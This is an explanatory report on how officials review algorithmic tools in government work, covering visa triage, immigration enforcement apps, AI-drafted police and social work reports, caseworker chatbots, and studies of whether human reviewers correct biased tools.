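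The EU's other new system, the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), will screen visitors who don't need a visa before they travel, but it is not yet in use. In the summer, AFAR's *Travelers Get a Reprieve as Europe Pushes Back Its ETIAS Entry Requirement* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that the launch had slipped to 2027, although the official website still gave the end of 2026.

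Under the EU's 2018 ETIAS regulation, software will approve applications that produce no hit, meaning no match with a police or migration database, a watchlist or a set of risk indicators. If there is a hit, staff at a central unit run by Frontex, the EU's border agency, will first check whether the record concerns the applicant. If it does, or if they can't tell, a member state's national unit will examine the case and decide. The national unit may not refuse someone automatically because of a risk indicator. EU rules on airline passenger data also require a person to review each automatic match.

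Splitting the review in this way makes sense, because a common name and a shared birthday can easily match an applicant to a stranger's record. But the central unit confirms only that the record belongs to the applicant, even if it is ten years old and concerns a minor matter. An official in the national unit who reads "verified" might think colleagues have also confirmed that the applicant is dangerous. The reviewers should at least have more time than an officer at a gate, since AFAR says that cases needing extra documents may take up to 14 days, and those needing an interview up to 30.

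### What sorting does to a visa application

A tool may sort visa applications without recommending a decision. The UK's Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, used a "streaming tool" that rated each application red, amber or green based on nationality and other factors, according to EIN, an immigration law information service. The ministry agreed to withdraw the tool in 2020 under threat of legal action over discrimination between nationalities.

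Colour ratings can appear more accurate than they are if officers check red applications more closely than green ones. Suppose that officers receive 1,000 red applications and 1,000 green ones, and that 50 in each group contain false documents. If they examine the red applications at length and skim the green ones, they might catch 40 of the 50 in the red group but only 15 in the green group. In the ministry's records, red applicants would then appear nearly three times as likely to submit false documents, and a manager could cite those records to defend the ratings.

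The 35 fakes that officers missed in the green group are errors of omission. Statistics on overrides would not reveal them, because officials can't override a tool that only sorts applications into groups. To find these errors, a ministry would have to give a random sample of green applications the same scrutiny as red ones.

By the time the independent inspectorate for borders and immigration (ICIBI) carried out *An inspection of visit visa operations December 2022 to January 2023*, the Home Office had replaced the ratings with its Complexity Application Routing Solution. Officers may find "complex" a less loaded word than "red". Whether the new label changes how they read an application depends on the criteria the software uses to apply it, and on whether officers see it before the evidence.

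The Home Office also uses a triage tool to help decide which couples to investigate for a sham marriage. The Public Law Project (2023), a British legal charity, complained to a parliamentary committee about how little the government had disclosed about the tool. The information regulator had already let the ministry withhold some of the criteria, on the ground that publishing them would help people evade the checks. A couple who suspect the tool picked them because of their nationalities therefore can't easily find out whether it did.

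### IPIC and the cost of saying no

The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool helps enforcement staff choose what to work on next. The fullest official description is in *Decision notice* (2024), a freedom-of-information ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data regulator. The tool uses written rules to include or exclude cases that meet certain conditions, then lists the results in order of priority. Each result is a recommendation for an immigration action staff might consider next, which an official accepts or rejects.

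The ministry told the regulator that IPIC was not trained on past cases and does no profiling. If so, IPIC is more like Avola, the Dutch rule engine, than a system that learns from data, although campaigners call it AI.

Privacy International and the Home Office disagree about what IPIC recommends. The campaign group spent a year obtaining redacted training materials and assessments. It says in *Automating the hostile environment* that the training materials mention recommendations on deportations, immigration bail conditions and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets EU citizens who lived in Britain before Brexit stay. The Home Office insists that IPIC only suggests which case a caseworker should take up, and never whether to grant or refuse an application or bail. The regulator accepted this.

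Both descriptions could be accurate. A prompt to review a man's bail conditions doesn't specify what they should be, but it leads staff to scrutinise his case that day and not someone else's. Staff who treat the prompt as a sign that something is wrong with his case may also look harder for a reason to act.

The disclosed documents confirm that the tool makes it harder for officials to reject a recommendation than to accept one. Officials who reject a recommendation must write an explanation and tick boxes to give their reasons, according to EIN's summary of the Guardian's reporting. Those who accept one don't have to explain anything. Privacy International also found that officials have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

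Explaining why a recommendation was rejected takes little time compared with checking cases. Suppose an official receives 50 recommendations in a day and needs five minutes to check each one and three minutes to write up a rejection. If six are wrong, the checks take more than four hours and the explanations take 18 minutes. An overworked official would save far more time by skipping the checks, so dropping the requirement to explain rejections would not be enough to make officials look at the files.

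The requirement probably matters most when an official has read a file and feels uneasy but cannot say exactly why. Allegheny's call workers, who also had to justify rejecting a flag, sometimes accepted one against their own judgement.

The requirement also means that a supervisor can read why an official rejected a recommendation, but can't tell from the record whether an official who accepted one spent ten minutes on the file or two seconds. When Privacy International later complained to the regulator about two Home Office algorithms, lawyers supporting the complaint said that officials sometimes accepted IPIC's recommendations without giving any reasons, and that the Home Office was using the tool in cases of people in immigration detention. The software had not asked for reasons, so their absence doesn't prove that the officials failed to think. It does leave a lawyer trying to challenge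 the decision with no reasons to examine.

The shorter time officials have to change an accepted IPIC recommendation is harder to defend. An official who wrongly passes over a case has longer to correct the mistake than one who wrongly marks a person for enforcement, though the second mistake may be much worse for the person. In Spain's domestic violence system, by contrast, officers can depart from the score only in the direction that does less harm if they are mistaken.

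The Home Office reasonably replies that it sets no targets for how many recommendations staff accept and that it encourages them to reject unsuitable ones. It also points out that accepting a recommendation does not start the action, because someone still has to enter it in the main casework system. The regulator found support for much of this in the user guides. But it was ruling on whether the ministry could keep parts of the documents secret, and instructions don't show how staff behave when they have a backlog. Officials may also treat entering an accepted recommendation in the second system as paperwork.

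As with Avola, even a careful check can fail if the records are wrong. Privacy International says that thousands of people have appeared in immigration records with an incorrect name, photograph or immigration status. A woman whose record wrongly shows that her permission to stay has run out could produce the letter that extends it. But the Home Office doesn't specifically tell people that it has used the tool in their case, according to a press report on Magzter. The same report said that about 41,000 asylum seekers were facing removal action.

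The ministry reviews IPIC's data and rules every year using a random sample. According to its description to the regulator, this review checks the tool but not whether officials catch its mistakes. The most useful figures would be how often staff reject each type of recommendation, how long they take to accept one, and how many acceptances a second official would reverse after reading the whole file.

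### Mobile Fortify

American immigration agents can use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph someone's face with a phone and search government databases that include passport, visa and border photos. They may have only seconds to consider the app's answer, with a frightened person in front of them. According to The Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology*, Customs and Border Protection developed the app from technology already in use at official border crossings, and at first only Border Patrol agents near the southern border had it. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) now uses it far from any border. Officials said agents had used the app more than 100,000 times.

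The app may pick the wrong person, or it may pick the right person and return an outdated record, such as an old visa for someone who has since become a citizen. Scanning the face again can't reveal an outdated record. The Croatian news site tportal reports in *Aplikacija izazvala pobunu* that American courts had earlier found some of the databases too unreliable to justify arrest warrants.

A second scan can expose a wrong identity, though, because if the two results differ, at least one must be wrong. The same tportal article cites a report by the news outlet 404 Media that the app gave two different names for a woman in custody, both wrong. Two matching results are much weaker evidence that the identity is right, because the app may match the same face to the same look-alike twice.

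Abdikafi Abdullahi, an American citizen born in Somalia, says the app misidentified him too. In January 2026 about a dozen agents surrounded his car at Minneapolis airport and demanded proof of citizenship, which he refused to give. He says a scan brought up someone called "Ali". The agents scanned him again, failed to identify him and walked away, according to Mother Jones' *A knock on the window and a glimpse of America's surveillance future* (2026). If his account is right, these agents did not act on a doubtful match, though they may have been more careful because he and a small crowd were filming them. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees both agencies, would not answer the magazine's questions about the case.

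A stop in Chicago shows how much weight agents may give the app, although its result was correct in this case. IBTimes UK's *ICE Facial Recognition Tech* carries the account of Jesus Gutiérrez, a 23-year-old US citizen whom agents stopped as he walked home from the gym without his identity card. He told them he was a citizen and searched his phone for a copy of his papers, but they handcuffed him in their car. Then they scanned his face, and one of them said he was telling the truth. The agents let him go after driving him around for about an hour.

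DHS officials say the app reduces the number of people with legal status who are detained, and Gutiérrez's release fits that claim. But the agents could have waited for him to find his papers. If they would believe him only after the app supported his account, a wrong result would have left him no way to persuade them. Journalists cited by tportal say some agents have gone further, ignoring documents that contradicted the app or treating its result as final proof of identity. An agent who reads a valid document and still follows a wrong match would show the strong form of automation bias.

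Nobody can tell from these cases how often this happens. People who film an encounter or speak to a reporter are few and unusual, and someone deported by mistake may never reach a journalist. DHS says that the app uses a high threshold for a match and searches only limited immigration databases, but it has not published an error rate. If one result in 200 were wrong, 100,000 scans would have produced 500 wrong results. The department could show how agents handle wrong results by recording, for each scan, what the person said or showed, what the agent did and who the person turned out to be.

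Even a correct hit can cause trouble if an officer misunderstands what it means. During an operation in Florida, an officer told a Wall Street Journal reporter that if people had ever been arrested and their photo was in a database, "we'll get a hit". The databases also hold photos of people who only applied for a visa or crossed a border, so an officer who assumes that a hit means a past arrest may treat an ordinary visitor as a suspect.

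Many more officers may soon need to understand this. Cox (2026), in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, revealed a plan to give local police an app that checks a person's immigration status by scanning their face. Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026) puts the number of departments at over 1,200, across 32 states, and Anderson (2026), in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, reported that some already had it. A patrol officer who stops a driver for a broken tail light could then also check the driver's immigration status, but would have much less experience than an immigration agent in judging whether the record behind the result is current.

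## What changes when the tool writes the notes or the report?

An official checking a risk score or a face match has one claim to accept or reject, but a drafted report may contain fifty, most of them correct. The official has to spot the few wrong ones in text that reads smoothly, and notice what the text leaves out. That takes much longer than checking a score and can use up the time the tool was meant to save.

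### Why a fluent draft is hard to check

Unlike a face match, a drafted paragraph usually comes without a score. A misheard name looks like a correct one, so the official can't tell which sentences need checking.

Omissions are even harder to notice. Suppose a mother tells a social worker several times that things are fine at home, and once, quietly, that her partner checks her phone. If the summary reads "mother reports no concerns", nothing in it shows that the remark about the phone was left out, so the social worker will notice the omission only by remembering the remark.

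The tool may also weaken that memory. People who write their own notes go back over the encounter while it is fresh and decide what mattered, but people who read a draft first start from the software's version. If a colleague said over the radio that the suspects had left a red car, the draft may mention the car, and the officer may later falsely remember seeing it. How often this happens is unknown, because trials with police have looked at writing speed and text quality, not at what officers remember.

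### Police reports from body-camera audio

Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and many police body cameras, launched Draft One in April 2024. According to Police Magazine, the camera uploads its audio over the mobile network, and the software transcribes it and drafts a narrative within minutes. Associated Press (2024) described an Oklahoma City sergeant who had spent nearly an hour searching for suspects with his dog. Writing the report would normally have taken him another 30 to 45 minutes, but the software drafted it from the sounds and radio chatter his microphone had picked up.

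The software works from sound, so a draft can't reliably include what the officer saw unless somebody mentioned it. As Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for Massachusetts police chiefs, said in Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?*, "The language model was not there, only the officer was." If a man silently reached for his waistband, the officer has to add that, and in a use-of-force case it may be the most important fact.

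The main safeguards depend on the officer. According to *AI Writes the Police Report* (2026), a post on the commentator's blog SmarterArticles, officers fill in bracketed blanks, delete what is wrong and sign the result. The blanks make officers open the draft and add details, but they draw attention to the gaps, while an invented remark will be in a finished sentence elsewhere. Atstupenas also warned that officers may check the first few drafts against their notes and recordings, then stop reading closely after dozens of good ones. Axon says about 600 departments use the product, so many officers may already have reached that point.

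The evidence on time saved conflicts. Police in Fort Collins, Colorado, found that reports took eight minutes with Draft One and 23 without it, according to the Californian broadcaster KQED. But *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024), a trial that randomly assigned who used the tool, found no gain in writing speed. Random assignment matters because officers who can choose when to use the software may pick their simplest incidents, which are quicker to write up anyway. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial. Their deputy chief said that reviewing the drafts had reduced the time saved, according to the digital rights group EFF.

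Part of this conflict may arise because some officers review more thoroughly than others. An officer who finishes the report on a half-hour incident in eight minutes cannot have replayed the whole recording at normal speed. A department that reports large time savings should also check how much of the recording its officers replay.

Studies of the quality of AI-drafted reports have mostly judged the writing. In *Examining Quality and Bias* (2024), Axon's study of its own Draft One software, outside experts scored narratives without knowing which ones the software had drafted. Draft One's narratives scored better on terminology and coherence and about the same on completeness, neutrality and objectivity. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), a blind comparison of 113 pairs of reports run by the developers of another system, also found better terminology in that system's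 drafts. But someone who has only the narrative can't tell whether it contains an invented remark or leaves out the most important moment. In a newer study, 92 senior officers received 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One. The ACLU cites it as further evidence that the benefits may be illusory.

Noise is a particular problem. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) tested speech recognition software, though not Draft One, on body-camera footage. The software worked well for routine traffic stops, but in chaotic scenes it repeated phrases or missed key details. The ACLU cites customer reports of similar trouble with Draft One in pursuits, long interviews, traffic accidents and loud places. Drafts may therefore be least reliable for the incidents most likely to end in a contested trial.

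### What California requires

Since January 1, 2026, California has required police agencies to have a policy on reports that AI drafts from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. Under the State of California's *Penal Code section 13663*, each such report must name the program and state: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must also sign the report. *SB 524*, a summary by the law firm AW Attorneys, describes the signature as the officer's verification.

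The law also makes it possible to trace how a report was written. According to LCW's *SB 524 creates recordkeeping requirements for AI assisted police reports*, the software must record who used it, who edited the text and which footage it drew on. An AI draft does not count as the officer's statement. LCW says agencies must keep every draft for as long as they keep the final report, but the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, *SB 524*, indicates that lawmakers limited some duties to first drafts. On either reading, agencies must keep the software's original version, and a defence lawyer can compare it with the report the officer signed.

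That comparison shows what the officer changed, but not whether an officer who changed nothing replayed the recording or just signed the report. Disclosure mainly helps people who read the report later, and does little to help the officer find a mistake before signing.

### Transcription in social work

Social workers usually write up a visit hours later from brief notes, because writing during the conversation makes it harder to listen. Transcription tools record the conversation and produce a transcript, a summary or a draft assessment. In a pilot of one such tool, Magic Notes, staff finished case notes and assessments 50 to 60% faster and transcripts were more than 96% accurate, according to Coram (2025), a British children's charity.

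If "96% accurate" means that 96 of every 100 words are right, a 9,000-word transcript of an hour's conversation would contain about 360 errors. Most would be harmless, but a missing "not" can reverse what a child said. The figure covers only the transcript, but busy colleagues will read the summary, which can be wrong even when every word of the transcript is right.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 local authorities in 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organisation. Many valued the time the tools saved. Eichler (2026), in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*, writes that views on the tools' accuracy and on who had to check the output varied widely. Employers nevertheless held social workers fully accountable for the output, often after little training, according to Information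 for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools*. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing from a Christian charity, mentions false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records. The interviews show that a team can assume someone is checking when nobody has agreed to do it, but they can't show how common false warnings like these are.

Staff can catch errors in an AI draft by comparing it with the recording, but this is slow. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) discusses an AI transcription tool that police in Hertfordshire, England, tried on calls and stopped using. According to the paper, officers won't remember a whole conversation well enough to correct the transcript from memory, and accuracy can depend on a person's accent and emotional state, such as whether they are crying. Transcripts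 may therefore be worst for the people who most need an accurate record.

### A child protection report in Victoria

In 2023, a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to help write a Children's Court report about a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences. According to the state information commissioner's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), the child's father had reportedly used a doll for sexual purposes. The court report presented the doll as a strength of the parents' care, because they had given the child "age-appropriate toys".

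About a week after the worker submitted the report, a legal officer reading it before another hearing noticed that it looked like the work of an AI tool. The wording didn't match what child protection staff learn to write, and some sentences were oddly structured. The department confirmed that the worker had used ChatGPT, and it reported this to the commissioner in December 2023. The error understated the danger to the child but did not change any decision by the court or the department.

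A reader who didn't know the allegation would see nothing wrong with a sentence about suitable toys. The legal officer was suspicious partly because the writing was clumsy, which is worrying because newer models write more smoothly.

The department then reviewed a year of cases from the worker's wider unit and found 100 with signs of possible ChatGPT use. Nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of its workforce, had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. The department accepted that it had broken privacy rules, but said the investigation had not found that staff used AI to generate content for sensitive work. OVIC replied that, on the balance of probabilities, it had. It ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child protection staff until November 5, 2026, because the department could hardly see what staff typed into them or how they used the results.

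### The football match that never took place

On November 6, 2025, the English club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv of Israel in Birmingham without away supporters. A safety advisory group convened by the city council had recommended the ban on the advice of West Midlands Police. This account draws on the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a parliamentary report, and Cooke (2026), *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary.

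- On October 1, the force asked Dutch police about violence around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam the year before. Nobody recorded the meeting, and the officer who took notes later threw them away.
- On October 10, a senior commander wrote to the advisory group, which had asked for clearer reasons. The letter contained inaccurate claims about Amsterdam, some of which came from an AI search.
- On October 16, the group advised the club to give away supporters no tickets.
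- On October 24, after public criticism, the group reconsidered the matter with a written police report in front of it. The report cited a match in 2023 between Maccabi and West Ham United, another English club. There had been no such match. A member of the force told inspectors that Microsoft Copilot had invented it.
- On December 1 and January 6, the chief constable, Craig Guildford, denied to MPs that AI was the source. He corrected this on January 12, and the committee accepted that he had not been aware of it.

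The invented match can't have caused the original ban, because it first appeared eight days later. The AI-generated claims about Amsterdam could have had more influence, since the commander had already sent some of them. Not all the errors came from software. Guildford called the report's figure of 5,000 Dutch officers a "professional assumption".

Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had shaped the force's case against the Maccabi fans. The force's report accused them of throwing members of the public into a river, although official Dutch documents that the force had reviewed described other people throwing a Maccabi supporter into a canal. Selten and colleagues' warning about errors that fit officers' existing beliefs applies to errors made by co-workers as well as by tools.

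A quick look at West Ham's past fixtures would have exposed the invented match. But once someone had copied the claim into a police document, it looked like the rest of the text, and senior officers had no reason to suspect it. Some of the report had not gone through the force's intelligence staff, who might have asked for a source. In August 2026, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC, 2026) said it was investigating an allegation that a staff member took false information from AI searches and failed to keep it out of briefings. It had not yet decided whether anyone had a case to answer.

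### What a recording can and can't correct

A draft can mislead because of what the official asked for. In a case that reached the Court of Appeal in September 2026, an English police officer had given Copilot the transcript of a victim's interview and asked for the "most impactful" statement possible. According to Dolan and Hill (2026), in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, the officer wanted it to meet the criteria for a higher sentence and make a judge weep. The statement drew on what the victim had said, so comparing it with the interview might have revealed few false facts. The officer was directing the tool rather than deferring to it, so this wasn't automation bias, but a supervisor who read only the finished statement might not have noticed the officer's influence.

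| Problem in the draft | Would replaying the audio reveal it? | What else could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A misheard word or an invented remark | Yes | The other person's own account |
| A remark that the draft omits | Yes, if the official replays all of it | Notes made during the conversation |
| Something the officer saw but nobody mentioned | No | Video, or notes the officer wrote before reading the draft |
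| A fact with the wrong meaning, such as the doll | Probably not | A reader who knows the allegations |
| Wording designed to provoke a harsher sentence | Only partly | The instructions the official typed |
| A false claim about outside events, such as the West Ham match | No | The original source |

Listening again helps most with errors of hearing. For the last three problems, an agency needs to keep the official's instructions to the tool and the source of each outside claim. Asking the tool for its reasons afterwards does not replace these records. Thorne points out in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* that the software may generate the explanation too, in which case it is not a record of how the tool reached its answer.

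### Assistants that answer questions about benefit rules

Caseworkers can also ask a chatbot whether, for example, a pensioner may deduct the cost of travelling to a doctor. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, measured what happens when the answer is wrong. They recruited 125 nonprofit caseworkers in Los Angeles, who help people apply for food assistance but don't decide claims. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions, based on common errors in real cases, without looking anything up. A control group of 31 saw no suggestions. The other 94 saw one beside every question, and the researchers varied the share that were correct from 53% to 100%.

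Caseworkers who worked alone answered 49% of the questions correctly, and those with suggestions averaged 70%. The results for individual questions are less reassuring. The table shows the share of correct answers for the 35 questions on which at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
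| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

On easy questions, about six in ten of the caseworkers who would have been right alone seem to have answered incorrectly when given a wrong suggestion. The physicians in the earlier experiment gave up about a third of their correct answers. On hard questions, caseworkers with a wrong suggestion scored below the 20 to 25% they would have got by guessing. They spent about as long on each question as the control group, so they weren't simply rushing.

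Caseworkers' ratings of the chatbot's accuracy also had almost no relation to its true accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and the caseworkers reported following about 70% of its suggestions. They sometimes relied on it too little, getting only 65% of the hard questions right even when every suggestion was correct.

An agency could use these figures to decide when staff should consult a chatbot. On easy questions, a correct suggestion raises staff accuracy by about 10 percentage points and a wrong one lowers it by about 45, so the chatbot helps only if it is right more than about 81% of the time. This threshold is rough, because only four easy questions came with wrong suggestions. A real chatbot for caseworkers, built by the company Nava, got 85% of a sample of multiple-choice questions right, but only 76% when the researchers asked the same questions in open-ended form. On hard questions,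 even a mediocre chatbot would help. Staff would therefore gain most by using it for unusual cases and relying on their own knowledge for routine ones.

The trial differed from daily work in ways that could push the results in either direction. Caseworkers at their desks can open the policy manual, but they also have to phrase the question themselves, and a bad question can produce a bad answer. More than a third of participants failed an attention check, but the researchers kept them in the main analysis because real caseworkers are often distracted too. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that chatbots should quote the relevant policy word for word so that staff can verify the answer. As with the physicians' citations, though, a quotation would help only caseworkers who check that it applies to the person they are advising.

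## Does a human reviewer correct a biased tool?

Agencies often answer criticism of a tool's mistakes by saying that a person makes the final decision. That answer is weakest when the mistakes follow a pattern, such as scores that are too high for one ethnic group. In a large European experiment, professionals advised by a discriminatory AI favoured the same people it did. But child protection staff in Allegheny County investigated Black and white children at more similar rates than they would have by following their tool alone. A likely reason for the difference is that the Allegheny staff knew things about the families that were missing from the tool's data, while the professionals in the experiment had little information about applicants beyond what the AI had.

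### Ben Green's case against human oversight

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, attacks the agencies' reply directly. His argument has three steps:

1. Governments rely on human oversight to make their algorithms safe.
2. People do not reliably perform that oversight.
3. The policies therefore make flawed tools look acceptable, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

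Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world to support the claim that governments rely on human oversight. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven demand "meaningful" human involvement. Allegheny County, for instance, argued that its tool would have few unintended effects because of "workers' willingness to use their own discretion".

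Green chose these documents because they discussed human oversight, so they can't show how many governments depend on it. He also acknowledges that several of the policies require tests of a tool's accuracy and fairness, so the reviewer isn't always the only safeguard. But he found no policy that required an agency to test, before using a tool, whether its staff could oversee it.

Green's evidence that people oversee tools badly includes both too much trust in a tool and poor decisions to override one. Police in London believed that live facial recognition matches were correct about three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, but typically to detain people whose scores favoured release, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. These examples don't separate the effect of a biased tool from that of a biased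 reviewer. To do that, researchers have to compare similar reviewers who are given a biased tool, an unbiased one or none at all.

### Twelve pairs of applicants

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house research service, tested this in 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The applicants were real people from an earlier stage, in which 528 members of the public added up numbers for five minutes and then decided how much of an investment's proceeds to give back to a lender. The researchers trained AI models to predict who would do well.

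The "generic" AI used each applicant's gender and nationality as well as their age, education, income and interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI left out gender and nationality. Each professional chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants, with advice from one of the AIs or none. They were paid according to how well one of the applicants they chose had performed. The researchers warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

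Despite the warning, the professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, though they didn't follow either much. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission team behind the study, concluded that the professionals had largely ignored the AI's advice.

But the advice changed who the professionals chose. Without an AI, they tended to prefer women to men and Germans to Italians. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic AI, they preferred men to women and still preferred Germans.

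Weak advice can have this effect if it always favours the same group. Suppose that, in 100 pairs of a man and a woman, professionals working alone would choose the woman 53 times. If the AI's advice switches just six of those choices to the man, they choose the woman 47 times, and women become the disadvantaged group. An agency whose staff rejected nearly half of a tool's recommendations would probably conclude that they were thinking for themselves, and might never check whether the tool's bias was affecting their decisions.

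The professionals also stated beforehand which kinds of applicant they favoured, and Germans tended to favour Germans while Italians favoured Italians. These preferences influenced their choices as much with either AI as with none. The advice therefore neither increased nor reduced the influence of prejudice, although the idea of selective adherence in the Dutch experiments would suggest an increase. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences.

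The design made it hard for reviewers to do any good. They had the same facts as the generic AI, and the only facts they had that the fair AI lacked were applicants' gender and nationality. They couldn't ring a former employer or ask an applicant a question. The generic AI also predicted performance better, with over 91% accuracy in the researchers' tests against under 85% for the fair one. Reviewers who wanted to earn more therefore had a reason to follow it despite the warning.

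In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Officials don't earn a bonus for picking good applicants, but a manager's target could affect them in a similar way. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) presents the study as evidence that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. This conclusion is fair for reviewers who have no evidence of their own.

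### The same score for different defendants

Green's doubts also rest on online experiments that he and Yiling Chen published in 2019, which are now mainly of historical interest. Participants used an algorithm's score to help them estimate how risky criminal defendants were. On average, their estimates were above the score for Black defendants and below it for white ones, according to *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022). This happened in every version of the experiment. The gap was smallest when participants made their own prediction before they saw the score.

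*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* also reports a later experiment that reused this version, and its results were less discouraging. The algorithm alone had a larger racial gap in its errors than any group of people who used it, even though the participants knew each defendant's race and the algorithm did not.

In another version, the software was trained to offer advice only in some cases. Participants in that group wrongly rated Black defendants as risky less often than the algorithm did, but they also missed more Black defendants who were risky. Their error rates for white defendants were about the same as the algorithm's. The racial gap therefore narrowed partly because participants made fewer mistakes of one kind and more of the other when rating Black defendants.

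The two sets of results suggest that when reviewers depart from a score, they can widen or narrow a racial gap. Green cites several studies of real courts in which judges widened it. An agency therefore can't predict from laboratory work which effect its own staff will have.

### Child protection staff and the racial gap

In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions of Allegheny's hotline staff with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child whom the screening tool rated high-risk. They looked only at cases that staff were free to close. The county then sent them better data, and they repeated the whole analysis. The table shows the share of children investigated, using the new figures from *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

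| | Black children | White children | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool alone, 2016–2018 | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff using the tool, 2016–2018 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

The first analysis had put the gap at 20 points for the tool alone and 9 for staff, so the main finding held up. However, the result on accuracy reversed. The tool was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff in the first analysis but 2 points less accurate in the second. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which is better.

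The last row of the table shows that staff decisions already had a gap of nearly eight points between Black and white children before staff had the tool. The gap was about the same afterwards, so staff seem to have stopped the tool from widening it, but they didn't make it much smaller.

Some of the 10.8-point gap between the staff and the tool may also have causes other than overrides. The new analysis used corrected scores, but for much of the period a software fault showed staff different ones. The size of the gap also depends on the county's cut-off for "high risk".

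A smaller gap between groups isn't necessarily fairer, because nobody knows how many children in each group needed an investigation. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes research on the Allegheny tool as showing that workers reduced racial bias by overriding "erroneous decisions", but Cheng's figures can't show which decisions were erroneous.

A randomised trial in a Colorado county gives stronger evidence about outcomes, and there the tool may have corrected the staff. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied 4,681 children reported to child protection between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers decided which families to investigate, and chance determined whether they could see a risk score from 1 to 20. The score relied mostly on the family's past contact with child protection. It did not use race or the new allegation, which the team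 read out before looking at the score.

Children whose teams could see a score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though this narrowly missed statistical significance (p=0.068). A combined index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment was also lower (p=0.046). The teams didn't achieve this by investigating more high-scoring children. Their notes more often mentioned who had custody and, for higher-scoring children, what had changed in the family. The score seems to have prompted them to ask better questions about the new report.

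Without the tool, teams investigated Black children nearly twice as often as other children with similar scores. With it, they investigated low-scoring Black children at about the same rate as other low-scoring children. Only 170 Black children took part, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23, so this result needs repeating elsewhere.

Grimon and Mills also estimated that if the county had simply followed the scores, it would probably have investigated Hispanic and low-income children disproportionately. They found that the workers' judgement guarded against this. In this county, then, the workers and the score may each have corrected a different bias in the other.

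### When a reviewer can correct a bias

Reviewers can correct a tool's bias only if they would not make the same mistake themselves. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 20% of the families who need no investigation, and a caseworker using her own evidence would also be wrong about 20% of them. If her mistakes are independent of the tool's, and the county investigates only when both recommend it, it will needlessly investigate 4% of these families. If she is equally accurate but works from the same records as the tool, and the same entries mislead her, the figure will be close to 20%.

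The tool and the reviewer are especially likely to make the same mistake when the bias is in the records. If officials have visited one neighbourhood more often, its families will have longer files. A long file raises the tool's score, and it also worries a caseworker who opens it to check the score.

A biased tool can sway reviewers even when their own preference runs the other way. The professionals in the European experiment preferred women when they worked alone, but the generic AI still shifted their choices towards men. They had no information on their screens that could show the AI was wrong about a particular woman, whereas Allegheny's hotline staff could learn from callers that a score was wrong about a particular family.

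Extra information can also do harm. Judges know far more about a defendant than a risk score can include, yet some treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Information outside the tool's data helps a reviewer only if it is relevant to the decision. A caseworker may see from a payslip that a fraud flag is out of date, but a banker learns very little from an applicant's nationality about whether they will repay a loan.

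An agency can assess its own review process by listing what its staff will know that the tool's data leave out, then asking whether that knowledge would expose the tool's most likely mistake. If a benefits tool relies on outdated addresses, for example, a conversation with the claimant might expose the mistake, but a second look at the population register would not.

### Who takes the blame

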